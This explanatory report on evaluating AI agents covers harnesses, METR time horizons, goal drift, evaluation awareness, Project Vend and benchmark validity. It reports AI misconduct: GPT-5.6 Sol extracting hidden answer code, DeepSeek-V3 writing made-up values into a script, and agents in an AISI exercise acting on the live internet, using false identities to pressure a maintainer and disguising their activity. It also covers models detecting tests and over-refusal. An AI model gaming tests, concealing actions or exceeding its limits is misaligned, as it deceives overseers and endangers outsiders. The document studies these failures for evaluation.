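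The gap between Astra's best scores in the two harnesses isn't due to their different reasoning settings. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the other. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard score. TNW also acknowledges that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

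ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers because it tests all their models under the same conditions. But under this harness a model keeps only its notes from one move to the next, while the human players kept their ordinary memory. A person who had only notes would probably play worse too. The adapter score therefore seems to be better evidence of whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, while the Standard score is better evidence of how well it copes when it has to decide what to write down.

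A more elaborate harness doesn't always help. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, and found no significant difference. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. METR's scaffolds already let the models act, see the results and continue, so the products may have had less to add than the adapter did on ARC-AGI-3.

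Claude Code and Codex are also designed for a user who checks in on the work, but METR's tests had no such user. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, even though no one was there to reply.

### What a time horizon measures

METR used these scaffolds to measure time horizons, which estimate how difficult a task an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the original method. Researchers assembled 170 tasks, had people and agents attempt them, and recorded how long successful people took and how often each agent succeeded. They fitted a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for a task that the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of completing.

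METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that an agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people. An agent with a five-hour horizon may therefore work for much less than five hours. METR's staff also help the agent by choosing a suitable scaffold, adjusting it on practice tasks, restarting runs when the infrastructure breaks, and checking that the model had enough tokens. The agent has to divide up the work and carry it out, but people have already chosen a self-contained task and set clear criteria for success.

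Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most jobs. METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. We might try to estimate a stricter horizon by assuming that an agent fails at a constant rate as it works. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, then

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

For an 80% chance of success, *t* has to be log₂(1.25) × *h*, or about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. It was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

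METR's curve falls more gently than a constant failure rate would imply. It can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where *k* controls how steeply the curve falls. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply that *k* is about 0.58, which gives these predictions:

| Time a person needs | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 88% |
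| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 was apparently less reliable on short tasks, and more successful on very long ones, than expected from its 50% horizon. This is probably because length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If small errors building up over time were the only cause of failure, tasks of similar length wouldn't differ so much.

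The exact figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, which has only two parameters, so a model that does better on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Extending the curve to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds, which is not a credible estimate. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with flaws in far fewer than 1% of them.

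METR has since expanded its set of tasks and corrected a mistake in its analysis, but its measurements are less certain for newer models. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that this model's horizon was at least 16 hours and that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. *How to game the METR plot*, a sceptical post about an earlier set of tasks, similarly counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

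A time horizon measured on one kind of work is also weak evidence about another kind. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. GPT-5 failed 40% of the airline runs that Cao and colleagues recorded, although most of those requests would presumably take a clerk minutes rather than two hours.

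Removing the chain of thought also makes a large difference. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out steps. Models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. The tasks weren't METR's, so we can't compare the two horizons directly, but the result suggests that current agents depend heavily on writing out their steps.

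### Who decides what counts as success

METR (2026) obtained three very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, depending on how it treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same simple scaffold.

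METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

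The longest figure measures how well Sol can pass by any means, while the shortest measures how often it did the work as instructed. The shortest may underestimate what Sol could have done, because a model that finds a shortcut might also have been able to solve the problem without it. Extracting the answer shows some understanding of how the test works, but it doesn't show whether the model understood the software it was supposed to write.

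If people had not reviewed suspicious runs, the automatic score would have included the successes Sol got by cheating. METR also believes that two of the conditions, the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, can affect how often a model cheats.

### Adding an external checker

Developers can build checking into an agent. Subbarao Kambhampati, whom Millière and Buckner cite as a sceptic about reasoning traces, has proposed pairing language models with external checkers. The model generates an answer, a separate program tests it, and the model tries again if the answer fails. The pair can be reliable even if the model isn't, provided the checker is right.

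How much checking and retrying helps depends on why the agent fails. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its first attempts, and a perfect checker allows it five attempts at each task. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success, the agent eventually solves 97% of the tasks (1 − 0.5⁵). But if it always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third, and has an even chance on the rest, much like GPT-5 on METR's two-hour tasks, five attempts raise its success rate only to about 66%. The checker is still useful because it catches the remaining wrong answers, so the developer can pass those cases to a person.

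For the refund agent, a short program could read the booking time, ticket class, flight status and insurance from the database, and block any late cancellation by an uninsured economy passenger whose flight is still running. It couldn't tell whether an insured customer's reason is covered, because she explains it in her own words. It would therefore block two of the three combinations of conditions in which the policy forbids cancellation, but miss the third, an insured customer whose plans have changed. A person or a second language model would have to judge her reason, and the model could also make mistakes.

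The checker also makes the agent's success weaker evidence that the model understands the policy. Whoever wrote the checker understood the part of the policy it enforces, and the agent would now follow that part even if the model ignored it. The airline can still learn something about the model by recording the actions the model proposes before the checker steps in. If the checker blocks 20 of every 100 cancellations the model proposes, customers see an agent that follows the rules, even though a fifth of the model's proposed cancellations break them.

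### People also need support

It would be unfair to count all this help against language models, because people rely on help too. A human clerk works from a written policy, looks up bookings in a database that somebody else built, and may need a supervisor's approval for a large refund, but nobody concludes from this that she doesn't understand refunds. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil include this kind of dependence in their definition of an agent, whose actions and goals are always influenced by its history, repertoire and environment.

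Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* also rejects the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual, but does so to criticise claims that models act increasingly autonomously. If nobody's agency is entirely their own, needing a scaffold doesn't disqualify a model from having agency, but what it achieves with one isn't due to the model alone.

Using support is still different from being able to notice that it is missing. A competent clerk writes herself a reminder, asks a colleague about an odd case, and says so when the database is down. Some models can now supply part of their own support. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one more to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize attributes these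 results to the model and its tools together, because the human players could not run code. That is the right way to compare Astra with people. But Astra wrote the tools itself, so the results are also evidence of what the model can do when people give it only a place to run programs.

An airline could look for the same ability by switching off the refund agent's lookup tool in a few test conversations. An agent that understands why it needs the booking date should say it can't decide yet, or transfer the customer to someone who can find out. One that has only learned what refund conversations usually look like may well make up a date and continue.

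## How does behaviour change outside controlled settings?

Behaviour drift is a change in what an agent does even though nobody has changed the model. When an airline tests a refund agent, for example, it writes the customers' scripts, limits the length of the conversations and keeps the policy fixed. Once the agent is serving the public, its behaviour may drift because a customer sends something unlike anything in the scripts, or because a conversation goes on for so long that the agent stops following its initial instructions. It may also drift because the model treats requests that look real differently from those that look like tests, or because the airline changes its fares or booking system.

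### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied long tasks by putting four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In every simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and could buy and sell stocks. The researchers also sent it news stories and emails from investors and employees that argued for the opposite goal, but they never ordered it to change goals. They repeated each test 20 times and compared the results with runs that had no such pressure:

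$$\text{drift} = f_{\text{without pressure}} - f_{\text{with pressure}}$$

Here *f* is the fraction of its budget that the agent invested in companies that suited its goal. An agent that invests 80% of its budget in such companies without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted. Agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal between 0.25 and 0.37. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. Adding a few sentences that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model. Some of the drift may have come from a reasonable reading of short instructions. A human fund manager whose investors kept writing to her about emissions might also conclude that they wanted something other than profit.

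The agents' drift is harder to excuse when their instructions covered a change of goal. The researchers told them to pursue profits temporarily and go back to cutting emissions once the fund had met a target. The agents drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, but it didn't always sell all its old stocks. The other models were also worse at selling unsuitable stocks they already held than at avoiding new ones.

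To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. This kept the instructions just as far back in the text but removed the agent's record of chasing profits, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the users' messages and replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, as if the agents were continuing the pattern. A long record of doing something else therefore seems to matter more than distance from the instructions. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

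### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent's record can also contain its own errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect of these errors with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each worth a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its value to a running total. If the total is 12 and the next word is worth −30, the new total is −18.

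All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it answered directly. As in the Tower of Hanoi, small errors would add up even at a constant accuracy per turn, *p*. The chance of a perfect record would fall to *s* after

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

turns. For a 50% chance, that is 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 turns at 99.9%. But the models' accuracy didn't stay constant. It fell as the turns went on.

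This could have happened because the text was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these two explanations by rewriting the models' earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong. They marked only whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, so a wrong total didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy dropped as the proportion of errors rose, and increasing model size didn't prevent this.

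The researchers call this self-conditioning. We would expect it from a system trained to continue text, since one careless line of homework makes another more likely. The researchers also found the effect in more realistic agent tests, including one about online shopping.

Earlier mistakes may have little effect on reasoning models. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. It may also have helped that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh. Removing the history also helped models without thinking, but a refund agent needs the history because it contains the booking date.

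The Qwen3 result doesn't establish why accuracy per move fell as the puzzle grew in Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests. Those models wrote the whole solution in one answer, with their earlier mistakes still in the context. Sinha and colleagues found that newer reasoning models could do many simple additions in one answer. GPT-5 could add up the values of 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up the values of 432.

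### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that gets worse during a long task might make the same mistake every time or a different one in each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose the refund agent should refuse a request, and we count a refusal as 0 and an approval as 1. If it approves the refund in 3 out of 10 runs, its average answer is 0.3. The squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so 70% of the error comes from inconsistency. If it approves the refund in 9 out of 10 runs, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, so only 10% of the error comes from inconsistency. An agent that approves this often has probably learned a wrong rule.

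Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. The inconsistent part of a model's error grew as the model wrote more or took more actions.

Harder questions tend to need longer answers, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long ones were still less consistent, although about equally accurate on average. This doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, because a model may write more in the runs where it loses track of the problem. Letting models reason for longer made them slightly more consistent, which also suggests that length alone isn't the cause.

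The researchers predict that failures of very capable AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure can't fully support this prediction because it compares separate runs. An agent that carries out an elaborate, unwanted plan in one run out of ten would count as highly inconsistent, even though it acted purposefully during that run.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

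In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With very explicit instructions to maximise profits, they found practically no drift over 30 quarters, except in GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison. This result alone would suggest that developers had solved the problem.

They then gave the newer models a 30-quarter record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, an input these models were unlikely to have produced themselves. Each model took over for the next ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly carried on drifting. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually named the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to maximising profits.

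In a longer test in which the goal also changed, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. The other models invested new money correctly but kept the stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. They evidently recognised the goal but did not apply it to everything they held. An airline could cause a similar failure by upgrading its model and letting the new one finish conversations that the old one had mishandled.

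A simple test of obedience didn't predict which models would resist drift. When the instructions named one goal and the user's next message named the opposite, the two GPT-5 models always followed the instructions. Qwen3-235B followed them next most often, although it was among the models that inherited drift most readily. Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where they told them to put insured patients first while critically ill patients died in the queue. The amount of drift the agents inherited depended heavily on the setting, so the results for the fund may not carry over to refunds.

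### When the rules change

An agent may also fail to change its behaviour when it should. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profits for 15 quarters, then edited the original instructions, without announcing the change, to say that the goal was to cut emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits over the next ten quarters. The thinking version of Claude usually switched. Software that inserts the latest policy into a running conversation makes the same kind of edit, though a person might also miss an unannounced change to her contract.

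The experiment changed the agents' instructions during a task, but many changes after testing affect the world around the agent, including the mix of requests it receives. A test result is accurate only for the mix of requests in the test, so an agent's success rate can fall even if it handles each kind of request as well as before. Suppose the airline's refund agent succeeds on 95% of ordinary requests and 50% of requests about storms. If 2% of the test requests are about storms, it scores 94%. In a week when storms account for 60% of requests, it succeeds on only 68% (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50%).

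### Telling a test from real use

A test is even less informative if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined. The probes' AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, which means they would score a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

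Larger models seem to be better at recognising when they are being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), though the study covered only a few model families. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and often identified their exact purpose.

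None of these findings shows that the models acted differently, and the probes may have picked up superficial differences, such as the tidy format of exam questions. In 2025, Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem instead controlled reasoning models' awareness of being tested, and reported that doing so affected how much the models complied.

An airline without access to the model's activations could send the agent pairs of requests that differ only in how real they look. One version might come from "Test Customer 4" and the other copy the untidy wording of a real complaint. If the agent follows the policy more often for Test Customer 4, its test scores are too high. Evaluation awareness could also make an agent less careful, because a model that treats everyone as fictional has less reason to avoid harming them.

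### Claude's shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, supplied the software and the people who restocked the fridge. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and answered customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic.

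Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for dangerous items, but it lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. When someone pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

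The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It then said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After customers objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an imaginary meeting in which someone explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode. A short test would be very unlikely to catch behaviour like this.

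Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the shop's weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by December. The company had switched to newer models, shown Claudius what each item had cost, and given it a system for tracking customers. It had also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was among the most effective changes. Some of the improvement came from customers, who had grown tired of asking for discounts. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell how much came from the newer models.

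Anthropic had also assigned a second agent, built on the same model, to supervise Claudius. The supervisor rejected more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. A supervisor offers little protection if it has the same weaknesses as the agent it supervises.

Customers who still wanted to cause trouble found other ways. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them such contracts were illegal in the United States, as they have been since 1958. Claudius tried to hire another employee as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. It also accepted, without evidence, one person's claim that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the new boss.

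Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made the agents act like a friend who wants to be nice. Such an agent would give away discounts on its first day too, so much of this behaviour wasn't drift. Another possible explanation for the broken promise to end discounts is that Claudius lost track of the decision, because it relied on notes and couldn't keep its full history in view. Anthropic could have distinguished the two explanations by putting the decision in Claudius's permanent instructions and seeing whether the discounts came back.

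Andon Labs has since moved on to bigger businesses. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a San Francisco boutique where an agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent running a café advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. People still do the physical work. These accounts show how much responsibility agents now have, but they don't measure how often agents make mistakes.

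### Good engineering, bad research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research with no fixed measure of success. The research questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting changes in tabular data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the original authors graded the result.

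The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper concluded from a few failed methods that no method could work.

The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on an approach after five hours. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and both agents ignored rules about how long to explore that they had acknowledged early on. Kirgis and colleagues call this instruction drift and attribute it partly to the compaction of the agent's earlier text.

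The agents could also get criticism from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems the authors later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but neither started again, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. So the same model could identify a serious flaw as a reviewer without acting on it as a researcher. The reviews are weaker evidence of good judgment than they look, though, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right about these two.

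The failures weren't due to cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. The agents also dropped appealing claims when their own tests contradicted them. Five times, a helper agent reported false results, and the main agent caught the problem each time.

There were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the questions themselves, and may have preferred their own approaches. The researchers intervened three times, to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The fault also kept resetting the agents' sessions, which could have made them forget instructions, but the agent with 5 resets failed in much the same way as the one with 14. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed similarly in OpenAI's own harness, except that it ran out of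 money with nearly 100 hours left. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better. Some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their interpretation.

### Agents that acted on real systems

Unlike the research agents, which gave up on their goals too early, some agents have taken unsanctioned actions to pursue theirs. In July 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual internet traffic while testing models on a difficult computer-security exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence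 that any of the actions caused real harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted beyond its limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. We can't treat those runs as independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left behind.

The conditions were also unusual. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* stresses that AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters and deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't escape from a sealed environment. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own, but AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

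The agents in this incident may have thought the people they met were part of the exercise, because the targets in such exercises are normally simulated. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise without going outside the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to approach outsiders.

The agents may instead have understood the task and disregarded its limits. Some of them behaved this way even with correct instructions. When someone publicly challenged the agent that had used false identities, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. A person who did this would probably know it was wrong.

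Faulty instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, since it also occurred under correct ones, but an agent with correct instructions could still have mistaken real people for fictional ones. Concealment is also ambiguous, because an agent playing an attacker in a simulation would cover its tracks too. AISI says its evidence on what the agents took to be real is mixed. An agent's view may even have changed from one step to the next, since nothing forces a model to keep to one view of its situation.

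Evaluators could learn more by repeating the exercise in a sealed copy of the internet with simulated people and changing one condition at a time.

| What evaluators could do | If the agent misunderstood | If the agent disregarded its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tell it that everyone outside the exercise is real | It mostly leaves them alone. | It carries on. |
| Forbid it to contact outsiders | It complies. | It carries on, perhaps with more concealment. |
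| Make sure it knows that a permitted solution exists | It looks for that solution. | It still breaks the limits when that is easier. |
| Read its reasoning from before it first contacts anyone | It describes the people as part of the exercise. | It notes that they are real or off limits, then goes ahead. |

The main difficulty with the first experiment is that the agent may not believe what the evaluators tell it. If it thinks the whole situation is a test, it might carry on even though it would never harm anyone it believed was real. So evaluators would also have to check whether their statement changed the agent's view of the situation, for example with a probe or by asking it. Reading the agent's chain of thought could help too, since a model probably has to write out some of its plans to keep up a long deception. But the model may have recognised that real people were involved even if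 its chain of thought never mentions them, because models often leave things that influence them out of their reasoning.

The explicit ban would be the most useful experiment for anyone who writes instructions for agents. If it stopped the behaviour, the main problem would have been that the agents didn't infer a limit most people would take for granted. Evaluators could then write such limits into the instructions, though they would have to anticipate every one. If the behaviour continued, more explicit instructions would be little use, and evaluators would have to rely on restricting what the agents could access. AISI is already tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring, which should help in either case.

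## How can an evaluator tell narrow competence from general reliability?

Suppose an airline tests its refund agent on simulated customers, and the agent handles 80% of the requests correctly. An evaluator deciding whether the agent is ready for the public can't tell from the average of one trial whether it is narrowly competent or generally reliable. A narrowly competent agent could have earned that score with clearly worded requests, common ticket types and a database that never failed. A generally reliable agent would repeat its successes, keep most of them when conditions change, fail in ways the airline can predict, and do little harm when it fails.

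### Stating the claim before testing it

The evaluator should first write down what the airline wants to claim. "The agent understands refunds" is too vague to test. A better claim is that, given the written policy and access to the bookings, the agent takes the action the policy requires when customers write to it in English. She can then ask whether the trial has construct validity, meaning that it measures the claimed capacity and not something else.

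Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the key. In the airline example, the phenomenon is following the refund policy, the task is a simulated conversation, and the metric is the state of the database afterwards.

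In many benchmarks, the connection between these parts is unclear. About 78% of the articles defined the phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

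A refund test can easily go wrong in its choice of cases. The policy forbids cancellation in only three of the 32 combinations of its conditions. If the evaluator tested each combination once, an agent that approved every request would score 91%. If she instead chose cases so that the policy forbade cancellation in half of them, that agent would score 50%. To estimate how often the agent will succeed in service, she also needs a separate sample that matches the airline's real mix of requests. Bean and colleagues give a similar example from mathematics. The AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

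The trial also requires abilities that the claim doesn't mention, such as writing a tool call in the right format. Bean and colleagues recommend testing these separately. The evaluator could ask the agent only to look up a booking and report its date. If the agent can't do that, its wrong refund decisions may have little to do with the policy.

### Whether tests with the same name agree

Evaluators can also check a test by comparing its results with those of other tests. Two tests of policy-following should rank models in roughly the same order, and their rankings should agree less with the ranking from a test of something else. Psychologists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity.

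Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A reasoning test and a knowledge test often ranked the models as similarly as two reasoning tests did. An evaluator who has seen a model's high score on a knowledge benchmark may therefore learn little more from a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark. But one general ability could be raising both scores, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't correct for this. The tests might then still measure different things that tend to improve together, as height and vocabulary do in children.

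Some tests seem to measure something other than what they're meant to. One item in BBQ, a test of social bias, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A refund test could have the same problem. A request that arrives 23 hours after booking, from a customer in another time zone, tests date arithmetic as much as it tests the policy.

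How a test is scored also matters. Desai and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions, written answers checked against a key, and written answers graded by another language model. They found that a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (0.275 against 0.138). If the evaluator uses a language model to grade two refund tests, the results may agree partly because the tests share a grader, so she should check some of the grades by hand.

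The study found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. An airline agent that turns down every customer will never cancel a booking it should have kept, but it will also refuse legitimate requests. The evaluator should therefore report wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately. All of the study's benchmarks involved a single question and answer, so the exact patterns may differ for agents in long conversations.

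### Leaked answers and faulty answer keys

An agent can also pass a test by finding the answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes a test in which agents had to reproduce research results by running the original code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found one result in the benchmark's own online dataset and acknowledged that the dataset was for testing AI agents. When DeepSeek-V3 ran into errors, it edited the script to contain made-up values.

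Answers can also leak earlier, through the training data. Models did significantly worse on a new set of questions similar to GSM8K's, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that the original questions had leaked. They recommend keeping some test items private and checking the rest for contamination. An airline can guard against leaks fairly cheaply by inventing fares and rules that have never been online, and by having a program fill in new names, dates and prices for every run.

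The answer key may also be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton report that a 2025 check by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks. Some had the wrong expected outcome, and others were ambiguous. If every correct solution to those 24 tasks had been marked wrong, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. The real effect was probably smaller, but accuracy rose significantly across models when Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used all 50, so its airline scores probably understate what the models can do.

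Removing the faulty tasks also made the agents look better at judging their own work, probably because an agent that solves a task and is sure of its answer looks overconfident if the answer key marks it wrong. An evaluator who trusted the original key could have blamed the agents for errors in the test.

Twenty-six good tasks are better than 50 doubtful ones, but they are still very few. For an agent that succeeds on 80% of them, the usual 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way:

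$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{26}} \approx 0.15$$

Two agents that score 75% and 85% on these tasks could easily be equally good.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Once the evaluator trusts her test cases, she can use them to measure more than average success. Rabanser and colleagues studied how engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge a system's reliability, and found four recurring concerns.

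| Dimension | What the evaluator does | A failure she might find |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeats each request under the same conditions | The agent approves a refund three times out of five. |
| Robustness | Rewords requests, changes data formats and makes tools fail | The agent understands "Friday morning" but not "Friday AM". |
| Predictability | Asks the agent how confident it is and compares this with its results | Decisions made with 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time. |
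| Safety | Looks for broken rules and grades the harm | The agent refunds $200 for a delay when the policy allows $100. |

An agent can do well on one dimension and badly on another, so the evaluator has to measure them separately.

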